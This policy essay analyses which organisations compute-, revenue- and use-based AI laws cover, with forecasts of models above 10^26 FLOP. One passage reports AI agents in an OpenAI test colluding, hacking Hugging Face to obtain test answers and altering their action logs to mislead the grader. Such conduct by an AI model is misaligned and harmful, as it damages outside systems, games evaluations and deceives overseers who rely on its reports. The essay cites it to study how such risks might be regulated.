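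### How many more organisations do deployer laws reach?

Other parts of the EU AI Act regulate AI by its use, regardless of how much compute went into the model. The Act classes many systems for hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and border control as high-risk. A company that sells such a system must test and document it, and an organisation that uses it must follow the instructions, have a competent person oversee it and keep its logs. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed here.

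The number of deployers can be roughly estimated from the adoption surveys. The EU has about 1.5 million enterprises with at least 10 employees, and 20% of them, or about 300,000, used AI in 2025. In its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission assumed that 5 to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. If the same share of AI-using firms have a high-risk system, the high-risk rules reach between 15,000 and 45,000 enterprises, more than a thousand times as many organisations as the upper tier for models.

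The weakest assumption is that the percentage of firms with a high-risk system equals the percentage of applications that are high-risk. A firm with ten AI systems has ten chances to have a high-risk one, so the true number of firms could be well above 45,000. The estimate also leaves out firms with fewer than 10 employees and most public bodies, though police forces and welfare offices are among the Act's main targets. The estimate would be too high if firms mostly use AI for writing and marketing rather than for the regulated uses.

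Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, took a similar approach. The law puts duties on both developers and deployers of high-risk systems that affect decisions on jobs, housing, credit, insurance and education, according to the National Law Review's article on Illinois. At the 25% American adoption rate, about 37,500 of the state's roughly 150,000 businesses with employees use AI. With the same 5 to 15%, the law as signed would reach about 1,900 to 5,600 of them, plus companies from elsewhere that do business in Colorado. It exempted deployers with fewer than 50 employees from some duties, such as yearly impact assessments, so fewer businesses would have had all of them.

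A bank that uses Claude to screen loan applications could have duties under these laws even if it has never trained a model. Anthropic has duties under SB 53 whether or not anyone uses Claude for lending. The number of organisations that AI law covers can be five or 45,000, depending on the law.

### One fine-tuned model under each law

Suppose a company with $600 million in annual revenue sells recruitment software in the United States and the EU. It downloads an open-weight model that another developer trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and fine-tunes it to rank job applicants. The fine-tuning takes 10^22 FLOP, which 64 H100 chips could complete in less than five days.

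SB 53 does not cover the company, even though it earns more than $500 million and the finished model's total, which includes the original training run, exceeds 10^26 FLOP. To be a frontier developer, the company must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet that threshold, and it has used one ten-thousandth of that amount. New York's definition has the same wording, so the result is the same. Illinois copied California's thresholds and would probably treat the company the same way.

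The narrower reading of SB 53, in which fine-tuning a model does not by itself make someone a frontier developer, is much more convincing. A regulator could read the law more broadly, since its rule for adding up compute counts the original run as well as the changes. But that would make anyone who fine-tuned the model, even briefly, a frontier developer, which would contradict the Legislature's stated aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

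In the EU, the final guidelines of July 2025 replaced the April proposal's fixed limit with one based on the original model's training compute. A company normally becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of that compute, or 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP in this case. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The recruitment company is far below both limits.

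The company's software falls under the EU's high-risk rules because the Act lists software that ranks job applicants. The company is the provider of a high-risk system, and the employers that buy it are deployers. Colorado's law as signed would also have covered them, since it regulated hiring decisions and treated a company that substantially modifies an AI system as a developer. Under the federal framework, the NSA director would decide whether the model is covered, and would have little reason to choose it.

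The outcome changes if the company does much more training. The table shows the outcome at 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would occupy 100,000 H100 chips for about 23 days, and at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Rule | 10^22 FLOP of its own | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Not covered | Not covered | Large frontier developer |
| EU rules for models with systemic risk | Not covered | Provider | Provider |
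| EU rules for high-risk systems | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Colorado's law as signed | Developer | Developer | Developer |

The middle column also points to a gap in the state laws. Suppose the original developer had used only 6 × 10^25 FLOP and the recruitment company added 8 × 10^25. The total of 1.4 × 10^26 would make the model a frontier model, but neither company would have used more than 10^26. On the narrower reading, no frontier developer would be responsible for that model under California's law. This gap may come to matter in practice, because companies such as Cursor already do extensive training on top of other developers' open-weight models.

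### California's review of its definitions

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's three main definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The department must recommend whether to update them so that "frontier model" still refers to models at the frontier and "large frontier developer" still refers to well-resourced developers. An earlier draft would have let the state's attorney general adjust the definition directly. Under the final law, the department only advises the Legislature, which would have to pass a bill to change the definitions.

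The California Department of Technology lists what it must take into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law or guidance
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether a developer can tell before training or deploying a model that the law will apply to it
- how simple it is to work out who qualifies
- whether someone other than the developer can verify the answer

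The current compute test gives developers good advance notice, because they know the size of a training run when they plan it. A developer that keeps adding reinforcement learning to an existing model may have less warning, but it can still track how much compute it has used.

The test's main weakness is that even careful outsiders can't settle close cases without the developer's records, as Epoch AI's uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 shows. Revenue is easier to verify for companies listed on a stock exchange, but private companies can keep it confidential.

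A capability test would have the opposite problem, since outsiders can check a released model but its developer can't know the result before training. The department therefore has to decide how much advance notice to give up for a test that outsiders can check. Requiring developers to report their training compute to the state would avoid some of this trade-off, because officials could then verify who meets the existing threshold without changing it.

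The department must also follow any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as this fits SB 53's purposes. The June executive order has no public threshold, so it gives the department little to follow. Adopting the EU's threshold of 10^25 instead would bring in models well behind today's leaders, which is hard to reconcile with the instruction to keep the definition at the frontier. If the threshold stays at 10^26, it will gradually bring in such models too as training runs grow.

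The department accepted public comments until the end of May 2026. In August, the state's register of agency reports did not yet list a finished review (California Agency Reports, *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), includes the choice of companies among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

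That choice may soon matter more. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from an expert panel that would let state officials order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous AI system if its developer refused to act. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the panel also wants mandatory independent audits and a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. If those bills reuse SB 53's definitions, the audits and possible shutdown orders would apply only to companies that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP.

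## How many more developers will a fixed threshold take in?

A fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the level in the American state laws, will probably cover tens of models at the start of 2027 and a few hundred by 2030. The number of developers is much less certain, because one company can train many large models. The two main forecasts count only models, and Epoch AI lists forecasting the number of developers as future work.

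### How fast a threshold ages

The size of the largest training run depends on how much a developer spends on chips, how much speed each dollar buys and how long the run lasts:

largest run = hardware spending × speed per dollar × training time

In Epoch AI's May 2025 projection, spending has been roughly tripling each year, speed per dollar rises 1.3-fold and training time lengthens by about 13%. Together, these multiply training compute by about 4.4 a year, close to the 4.6-fold trend Epoch AI uses for the largest runs.

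The legal threshold stays where it is. If it equals the largest run today, and the largest run grows g-fold a year, then after t years

threshold ÷ largest run = 1/g^t

If the largest training run grows 4.6-fold each year, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run will equal 22% of the largest run after one year, 4.7% after two and about 1% after three. A law meant to cover only the largest run would then also cover runs about a hundredth of its size.

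Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in training compute since 2020 slightly higher, at fivefold a year. That growth may slow because training runs can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that frontier runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, but that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. Developers may reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. Eventually the compute used in the largest run may grow no faster than the total computing power of new chips, which is rising 2.5-fold a year.

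| Yearly growth of the largest run | Threshold after one year | After three years | Time to fall to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 40% | 6.4% | 30 months |
| 3.6-fold | 28% | 2.1% | 22 months |
| 4.6-fold | 22% | 1.0% | 18 months |
| 5-fold | 20% | 0.8% | 17 months |

How many more models a fixed threshold takes in depends on how many smaller runs there are. In a hypothetical industry, developers train 100 models every year. Counting the largest itself, 8 are within a factor of ten of the largest, 25 are within a factor of 100 and 50 are within a factor of 1,000.

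| Largest run that year (FLOP) | New models at or above 10^26 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 1 | 8 |
| 10^27 | 8 | 8 |
| 10^28 | 25 | 8 |
| 10^29 | 50 | 8 |

The fixed threshold takes in more models each time, although the industry trains no more of them than before.

### Epoch AI's three scenarios

To project the largest training run, Epoch AI assumes that the leading cluster of chips cost about $3 billion at the start of 2025. An H100 costs about $36,000 including servers and networking, the middle of Epoch AI's price range, so $3 billion buys about 83,000 chips. If each performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second for 100 days, the run uses 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI's Grok-3, the largest model known at the time, used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

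Epoch AI next estimates how other runs are distributed below the largest. It takes the notable models of 2010 to 2024 and expresses the compute of each as a fraction of the largest run, after allowing for the trend over time. A few models are near the top, and a long tail of others are much smaller. Epoch AI then reshapes this distribution so that a chosen number of models fall within a factor of ten of the largest run, and separately projects the total number of notable models a year. Finally, it draws that many models at random from the distribution, converts each fraction to FLOP and counts how many exceed the threshold.

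The three scenarios differ in spending, in the number of models and in how closely other models follow the largest run.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| New notable models in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, within a factor of ten of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
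| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints and only one or two developers keep spending at the highest level. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, and many developers stay close to the leader.

Epoch AI checked whether the world could supply enough electricity for all these runs. The median scenario needs around 50 gigawatts for training in 2030, about half of what Epoch AI expects all AI data centres to have. The aggressive scenario needs 700 gigawatts, which it calls plausible but unlikely. An earlier draft needed even more electricity, so Epoch AI cut its spending assumptions. Spending in the median scenario therefore grows more slowly than the trend it is meant to extend. Tripling $3 billion every year for five years would give about $730 billion, not $200 billion.

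This affects the 2030 count less than one might expect. By then 10^26 FLOP is an average size for a notable model, so the count depends more on how many models developers produce than on the size of the largest. The reverse is true in the first few years, when the number of models close in size to the largest matters most.

Epoch AI also tested its approach on past data. Using data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models above several high thresholds in 2024 and was off by 5 on average. Using data up to 2019, it was off by 8.5. These tests extrapolated training compute directly, so they provide little evidence about the spending assumptions. An error of five models also matters far more in a forecast of ten than in one of 235.

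The 2030 figures probably undercount all models, because the projection covers only notable ones with a compute estimate. Of the 324 known models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, only 84 met both conditions. The largest run at that point had used more than 1,000 times that much compute. If the largest run in 2030 exceeds 10^26 FLOP by a similar factor, the true number of models above that threshold could be four times the projection.

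Raising the threshold delays the growth but doesn't stop it. In the median scenario, models above 10^27 FLOP appear about a year after those above 10^26 and number more than 100 by 2030.

### How much of the year's compute goes to one run

Kumar and Manning published their forecast a month before Epoch AI did. They start by estimating the total compute that goes into training AI models each year, then decide what share the largest run takes and spread the rest over smaller runs in proportions based on past years.

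The forecast assumes that the largest run uses between 5% and 50% of a year's training compute. This share is a concentration ratio for a single training run, and it strongly affects the forecast. If developers use 10^28 FLOP for training in a year and half goes to one run, the remainder is enough for at most 50 runs of 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run takes 5%, the remainder is enough for at most 95. Greater concentration therefore makes the largest run bigger but leaves room for fewer models above a fixed threshold.

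If the largest training run has a share L of all training compute, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for training runs lies between 10,000 × L² and 10,000 × L. The range is 25 to 500 for a 5% share, and 2,500 to 5,000 for a 50% share. In Epoch AI's median scenario, all training runs together use about five times as much compute as the largest, so L is about 20% and the index is between 400 and 2,000. An index for developers would be higher if any developer has several runs.

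Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (90% intervals). They expect each year to add more models than the one before. Epoch AI's median forecast is 80 models above 10^26 by the start of 2028 and 235 by the start of 2030, which suggests roughly 140 at the end of 2028, near the top of Kumar and Manning's range. Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's records of past models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data.

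### What the count looks like in late 2026

Public data is not enough to tell whether the forecasts are on track. Epoch AI's itemised list stops in mid-2025, with 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and at most two above 10^26. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, brings the second count to at most three. Epoch AI's median forecast was ten models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose their compute, so the gap could easily be due to secrecy.

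The pace at which models passed the lower threshold gives a rough check on Epoch AI's forecasts. GPT-4 became the first model above 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, and within 22 months about 21 of the 33 models on the list had appeared. Grok-3 is now 22 months old. If models have passed 10^26 FLOP at the same pace, about 21 are now above it, which is between Epoch AI's conservative and median forecasts. The true number could be lower because runs of this size cost more, or higher because the leading companies now release models more often.

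The hardware for much larger runs exists. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, and at 40% utilisation it could complete a run of about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. If the largest run has grown 4.6-fold a year since Grok-3, it would now be about 7 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the Amazon campus built for Anthropic in Indiana at $35 billion, which may include more than chips and networking but is already above the conservative scenario's $30 billion for 2030. The conservative forecast for the 10^26 FLOP threshold therefore looks too low, and about 30 models by January is a reasonable guess.

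Kumar and Manning's lower bound of 103 models above 10^25 FLOP also looks too low. The last 12 models on Epoch AI's list appeared between February and May 2025, a rate of about 36 a year. At that rate, the total would pass 103 in 2027, more than a year before the forecast date.

All these dates are approximate because the compute estimates are. Epoch AI considers its "confident" estimates accurate to within a factor of three and its "speculative" ones to within a factor of 30. When compute grows 4.6-fold a year, a factor of three corresponds to about nine months of growth and a factor of 30 to more than two years.

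### Thresholds that move with the frontier

A relative threshold would keep the number of models much steadier. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that each year from 2025 to 2028 will bring 14 to 16 new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date.

The number of models a relative threshold covers stays steady only if concentration does. In Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030, between 3 and 56 models are close enough to the leader to be covered, a proportionally wider range than in its forecasts for the fixed threshold. A regulator who switched to a relative threshold would need to predict how many developers can keep up with the frontier instead of how fast it grows.

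*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommends using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. It advises raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. On Epoch AI's median forecast, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP would have passed 20 during 2026, so even the higher threshold would soon have needed raising again.

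They also describe two ways to make the threshold move automatically. A regulator could set it at a tenth of the largest known run, or tie it to the growth trend of frontier models, which depends less on any single run. By late 2026 these rules would give very different thresholds. The first would give 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of Grok 4's estimated compute. The second, if it started at a tenth of Grok-3's compute and rose 4.6-fold a year, would now give about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, more than any training run with a published estimate. The first threshold could be far too low if a company has kept a larger run secret, and the second could be far too high if growth has slowed. Both rules would work better if developers had to report their compute.

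Developers would also find it harder to plan. Under a rule based on the largest known training run, a rival's announcement could change whether a company's next model is covered. A model can also fall below a relative threshold because someone else has trained a larger one, without becoming any safer.

The EU can change its threshold but has no formula for doing so, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission can change the threshold without reopening the AI Act, but MLex reported before enforcement began in August 2026 that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

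### From models to developers

The 12 developers on Epoch AI's list had an average of 2.75 models each, although OpenAI alone had eight.

If the average number of models per developer stayed the same, the 235 models in Epoch AI's median scenario for 2030 would come from about 85 developers. If every developer had as many models as OpenAI did, there would be 29 developers. Five developers could produce all 235 by training nine or ten each a year. For comparison, OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025, though some probably shared a base model.

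Falling costs will tend to increase the number of developers above a fixed threshold. A training run of 10^26 FLOP cost roughly $70 million in mid-2024. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, and if that continues, the same run will cost about $8 million at the start of 2030. Many companies and some universities could pay that, but fewer will have a reason to when they can download a better model for free.

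Leading developers also add new models to the total every year, which raises the average per developer. For both reasons, the lower half of the range from 29 to 85 seems more likely. Most newcomers would probably earn less than $500 million a year and so have only the lighter duties under California's law. The number of large frontier developers should therefore grow more slowly than the number of developers above 10^26 FLOP.

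The forecast also depends on how a model is defined. Epoch AI counts a base model and its later versions once, so a company that keeps improving one base model with reinforcement learning adds no further models to the forecast, however capable the later versions become. A regulator that counted each version separately would have many more models to assess, but the same number of developers.

### What training compute misses

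Erben and colleagues explain that training compute is a good predictor of how accurately a model guesses the next word in a text, a weaker predictor of its average score over many tasks, and an unreliable predictor of its performance on any single task. This is a problem for safety law, since a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, may be quite specific.

Better training methods also let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI cites estimates of this progress ranging from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. At those rates, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take between 7 × 10^23 and 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in three years. A regulator would then have to lower the threshold by a factor of 6 to 150 to keep covering that capability, but raise it about a hundredfold to keep covering only the leading models.

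Reinforcement learning makes total training compute a less reliable guide to what a model can do. It can greatly improve skills such as mathematics and programming with a modest amount of compute, so two models with the same total can have very different abilities. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek spent about 20% of R1's training compute on the stages after pretraining, and consider this a possible sign of a wider shift. The laws count this compute, but a threshold treats every FLOP as equal, even though one spent on reinforcement learning may add much more to a particular skill than one spent on pretraining.

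The thresholds don't count computation at the time of use. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or make many attempts and choose the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an example in which a capability that would normally take 10^26 FLOP of training takes only 10^24, because the model uses much more computation for each answer. These figures don't come from an experiment, and the reduction will vary by task. It should be largest where a computer can check the answers, as with a mathematical proof or a working attack on software.

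Training a smaller model saves compute, but making many attempts at each answer uses extra compute every time. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might have about 90 billion parameters, and generating a word fragment takes roughly two operations per parameter. An answer of 1,000 fragments therefore takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, and 1,000 attempts at it take 2 × 10^17. After about 500 million answers produced this way, the developer would have used more compute than it saved by training the smaller model.

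A chatbot with 100 million daily users would reach that point within a week, so a company serving a mass market has good reason to train the larger model and cross the threshold. But a developer that needs only a few thousand very good answers, for its own research or for attacks on a few networks, can stay below the threshold and save almost all of the cost.

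## Should regulation apply to developers, models or users?

Overseeing a handful of frontier developers costs much less than overseeing thousands of businesses that use AI. But the small number of developers doesn't show that they can prevent harm. They control what happens during training and inside their own companies. They have less control over how an insurer uses a model, and almost none over an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The best target for regulation therefore depends on the risk, and laws for frontier developers can't replace rules for high-risk uses.

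Proposals differ mainly in their trigger, the condition that decides who has duties.

| Trigger | Measure it depends on | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| A model's training compute | How few developers can do the largest training runs | Dangerous models that need little training compute |
| A company's spending or revenue | How few companies account for most spending on AI development | Dangerous models from small companies |
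| A particular use of AI | How many organisations use AI for that purpose | Harm that arises before anyone deploys a system |
| A combination, such as compute and revenue | How far the groups that meet each condition overlap | Developers that meet only one condition |

### Rules triggered by training compute

Heim and Koessler made the case for compute thresholds in 2024. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI writing in their own names, supported such thresholds in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments to California's policy advisers. They argue that compute is the best available measure because it is clear, hard to evade and closely related to capability. Training runs often differ by a factor of ten or more, so most developers know which side of a threshold they are on. The compute used to run a model also matters,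 but when two models get the same amount, the one with more training compute tends to do better.

Concentration makes this approach practical. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that scaling up training takes scarce chips and energy, which regulators can track to find out who is attempting it. Identifying developers this way would be much harder if a hundred companies could train near the frontier.

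*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) contains the main criticism of training-compute thresholds, which is that they can miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model released in 2024, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that lawmakers can define training compute precisely. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP on a training run, 10^25 on repeating part of it after a crash, and 3 × 10^25 on generating artificial training data. The total is between 8 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26, depending on what counts, so two states with the same 10^26 threshold could disagree about whether the law covers the model.

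### Rules for the whole company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that develop AI. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier AI, and their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI last year or plans to spend that much this year.

Some serious failures have little to do with any single model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a skilled autonomous agent and the other is weaker but can explain how to make biological weapons. A company-wide rule can cover all these risks. It also avoids arguments about whether an updated model is "new", because the company can report regularly on every model it has.

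Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where a mistake in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Laws on medicines can focus on the product because a drug does not usually change after it leaves the factory.

They expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold. The growth figures only partly support this. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year, a rate that would take a company from $100 million to $1 billion in about 20 months. The compute used in the largest training run grows tenfold in about 18 months. A spending threshold does have the advantage that cheaper chips don't bring small companies above it.

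A $1 billion spending threshold can also miss an important developer. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, so its total development spending may have been below $1 billion, even though it was already one of OpenAI's closest rivals. A more efficient company could build more capable models on the same budget today. Splitting a company into smaller ones to stay under the threshold is a less serious loophole, because courts and regulators have long experience of treating related companies as one.

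### Rules for particular uses

Supporters of use-based rules want developers to be free to experiment and the law to apply where harm occurs. Such rules work equally well however many developers there are. Their cost depends on how many organisations use AI for the regulated purpose and whether those organisations share suppliers. If ten software companies sell nearly all recruitment systems, they can do most of the testing once for thousands of employers.

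A broad definition can make such rules very expensive. Texas's House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that even posting a job advert on social media might have counted, because an algorithm decides who sees it. The bill exempted small businesses, but many other companies would have had to answer technical questions about models they had not built.

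Use-based rules also come too late for some risks. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users probably won't be able to tell.

### Combined triggers

California's SB 53 already uses both compute and revenue to decide which companies need a safety framework. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommended a similar test, which would cover companies that train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. An oil company with one large model could meet SB 53's revenue test through oil sales but fail Anthropic's test, which counts only AI revenue and spending.

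A start-up that has trained a very capable model but has little revenue and a research budget of $800 million would escape Anthropic's rules, which cover only developers that meet two conditions. Requiring both protects small companies from unnecessary duties. If either condition were enough, the rules would cover the start-up but also many companies far from the frontier.

Congress is considering another combination in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by the newsletter writer amuse, explains that the bill would require large developers to have annual audits. Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would need continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation. Anthropic's spending in the first nine months of 2026 would probably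 be enough to meet the spending test. It spent almost $19 billion on computing in that time, and if two-thirds of that went to research, training and internal use, as in the first half of the year, it spent over $12 billion on those activities.

### Who can prevent the harm?

Suppose a thorough yearly audit of a frontier developer costs $5 million. Auditing five would cost $25 million. Even a basic $2,000 check of each of the 15,000 to 45,000 EU enterprises that may have high-risk AI systems would cost $30 million to $90 million. Oversight of developers is therefore cheap, but whether it works is a separate matter:

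share of harm prevented = share of the risk from covered developers × share of that risk they can prevent

The number of developers does not appear in this formula. The figures below are invented to show how much the result can vary.

| Risk | From covered developers | Share they can prevent | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model breaks out during internal testing | 95% | 70% | 67% |
| Criminals use an open-weight model to attack software | 30% | 50% | 15% |
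| An insurer's AI system wrongly refuses claims | 90% | 10% | 9% |

*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, describes a real case of the first kind at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws. Several AI agents communicated through a shared software repository and together hacked Hugging Face, the website for sharing models, apparently to find the answers to the test. They then altered the records of their actions to mislead the automated grader.

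Hugging Face could have had stronger defences, but only OpenAI could have isolated the agents properly or stopped the test. There was no deployer to regulate, and a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. This is the strongest case for regulating developers.

Even so, a law can apply to the right company without covering a particular incident. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the types of critical incident that developers must report under SB 53, most of which involve death, injury or a catastrophe. A break-in that hurt nobody would count only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. Legislators narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

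Open-weight models are harder to control. The Chinese developer Z.ai could have weakened GLM-5.3's hacking skills before release or kept the model private. Once people have copies, Z.ai can't recall them, and a criminal who downloads one will ignore any rules for deployers. The best remaining defence is for software makers to find and fix flaws before attackers use them. This is difficult because attackers can work from fixes that have not yet reached users, as GLM-5.3 did in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment.

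Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. They suggest that a second set of rules for companies might help if only a few companies make these models. Otherwise, they favour large investments in protecting critical infrastructure, which Anthropic also recommends.

Developers that trail the leaders create a similar problem even if nobody releases model weights. If the leaders withhold a dangerous capability and a competitor the law doesn't cover matches it six months later, the law has delayed the harm by six months. That delay can be very useful if software makers and governments use it to prepare, but it doesn't prevent the harm.

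The insurer makes the decisions that matter most, choosing which medical records the system receives, how readily the system refuses claims, and whether a person checks the result. It can also compare refusals with successful appeals, which the developer normally can't see. The developer can correct general biases and warn against unsuitable uses, but two insurers could use the same model and treat their customers very differently.

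### Amodei's proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei outlined a federal law that would slow frontier development enough for safety work to keep up. Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

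- risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model, uses it internally or releases it
- tests and audits by the government or approved outsiders, with power to block a model
- independent evaluators inside companies, with access similar to an employee's
- a wait of roughly 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help improve the next one
- safety standards that depend on a model's capabilities

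All five put duties on developers, and most apply before the public can use a model, so they suit the risks that overseeing developers addresses best. They would do little about the insurer, but Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

The effect of the waiting period depends on which developers it covers. If a leader is six months ahead and waits 90 days before using each of two new models in its research, a follower with no such limit could in theory catch up. The real effect would be smaller, since the leader can continue other research and followers learn partly by distilling the leaders' models. Waiting voluntarily would still be risky for a single company, which is a good argument for a rule that covers all of its close competitors. An American law would have little power over Chinese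 developers that don't operate in the United States.

Some critics think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports risk assessments but expects that companies will be able to game them. Anthropic, for example, wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its existing safety policy.

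David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, objects for the opposite reason. In Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he calls the plan "regulatory capture" because big laboratories can absorb its fixed costs but the makers of small custom models can't.

Sacks argued in September that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down without new laws. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he said they had a duopoly on the frontier "by any reasonable metric". This is an overstatement, since four other developers were within half a year of the top capability score in August, and Google DeepMind had about as much computing power as OpenAI.

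Even a real duopoly might not slow down voluntarily, since each company would risk losing customers to the other. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. Sacks replies that legal liability and customers' demand for reliable products already give developers reasons to be careful. That is true of harm a court can trace to one company, but a company can't pay for a catastrophe whose damages exceed its assets.

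The disagreement about whom to regulate is smaller than it sounds. In October, Sacks criticised Anthropic's draft bill but said that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to "true frontier companies". He objected to its threshold of 10^25 FLOP and predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

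A compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP alone could cover many start-ups. A training run of that size cost about $7 million in mid-2024 and may now cost $3 million, which many of them can afford. But the revenue and spending tests from Anthropic's June framework would exempt nearly all of those start-ups. Which developers the bill covers therefore depends much more on those tests than on the compute threshold.

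### Would rules for a few firms entrench them?

Fixed compliance costs fall hardest on small companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.04% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion and 40% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. Exempting companies below $500 million limits the burden to 4% of revenue, but a company that grows from $499 million to $501 million then gains $2 million in revenue and $20 million in costs. Graduated duties, like California's lighter ones for smaller frontier developers, reduce this jump in costs.

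A slowdown could affect competition even if compliance were free. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' concern that a slowdown would strengthen the leading laboratories just as many others are trying to catch up. Whether it would depends on which companies have to slow down. Followers would gain ground if only the leaders had to, but if every company near the frontier did, the current order would be more likely to last, and the leaders could keep earning money from the models they already sell. The concern is reasonable because Amodei's proposals include companies near the frontier.

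But leaving the market alone could also concentrate it. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant companies could absorb their rivals after a crash unless regulators act first. A market in which a few companies can outspend everyone else may not stay open to competitors for long, so a safety law's effect on competition has to be compared with what would happen without the law.

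Another danger is capture, in which regulated companies gain too much influence over their regulator. Having so few frontier developers makes capture more likely, partly because they employ many of the people who understand the technology. The American Conservative points to personal and financial links between Anthropic and the backers of METR, a leading independent evaluator. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. That much money gives Accenture a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic.

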